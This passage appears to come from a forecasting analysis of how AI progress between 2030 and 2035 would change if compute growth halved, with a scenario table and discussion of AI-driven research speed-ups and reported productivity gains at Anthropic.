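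Whether AI's contribution keeps growing matters more than how large it is now. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, doubling the research input once makes methods about 1.9 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and then growth returns to its old rate. The total gain equals about three months of progress. To sustain a faster pace, AI has to become a better researcher every year. Anthropic employees told METR that the newest internal model made them 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for its predecessor a few months earlier. If true, that growth would be fast enough to meet the sevenfold requirement, but a twelvefold gain in productivity is hard to reconcile with progress that only doubled.

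### If compute growth halves in 2030

If compute quadruples every year until mid-2030 and doubles every year after that, it will grow 32-fold between mid-2030 and mid-2035 instead of 1,024-fold. The table gives the progress made in those five years, measured in years at the old pace. The last column assumes that time horizons had been doubling every seven months.

| View | Years of progress, 2030–2035 | Growth in time horizon |
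|---|---|---|
| Compute growth does not slow | 5.0 | 380-fold |
| Progress is proportional to compute growth | 2.5 | 20-fold |
| The same, but human research staff keep growing | 2.8 | 26-fold |
| The same as the second row, but AI doubles research input once | 2.7 | 26-fold |
| Methods improve half as fast, but only after two and a half years | 3.2 | 46-fold |
| Methods improve as fast as before | 3.9 | 110-fold |
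| AI doubles the pace of all progress and keeps it doubled | 5.0 | 380-fold |

The rows with 3.2 and 3.9 years use the split from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which compute contributes about 6 points a year and better methods about 8. In the last row, the speed-up from AI exactly offsets the slowdown. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's speed-up would give 3.3 to 7.5 years. The result could be even higher if AI's contribution kept growing.

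A forecaster who gives weight to both the compute limit and AI research might expect the five years from 2030 to 2035 to bring as much progress as three to four years did at the earlier pace. That is a clear slowdown, but AI would still be far more capable in 2035 than in 2030.

Halved growth is also a milder slowdown than level spending would cause, because compute that doubles every year still requires budgets to rise by about 43% a year. On a level budget, a single machine's speed grows by a factor of only 1.4 a year, about a quarter of the old growth rate. If progress fell in proportion, five years would bring only 1.2 years of progress at the old pace, and AI would have to make research about four times as fast to make up the difference.
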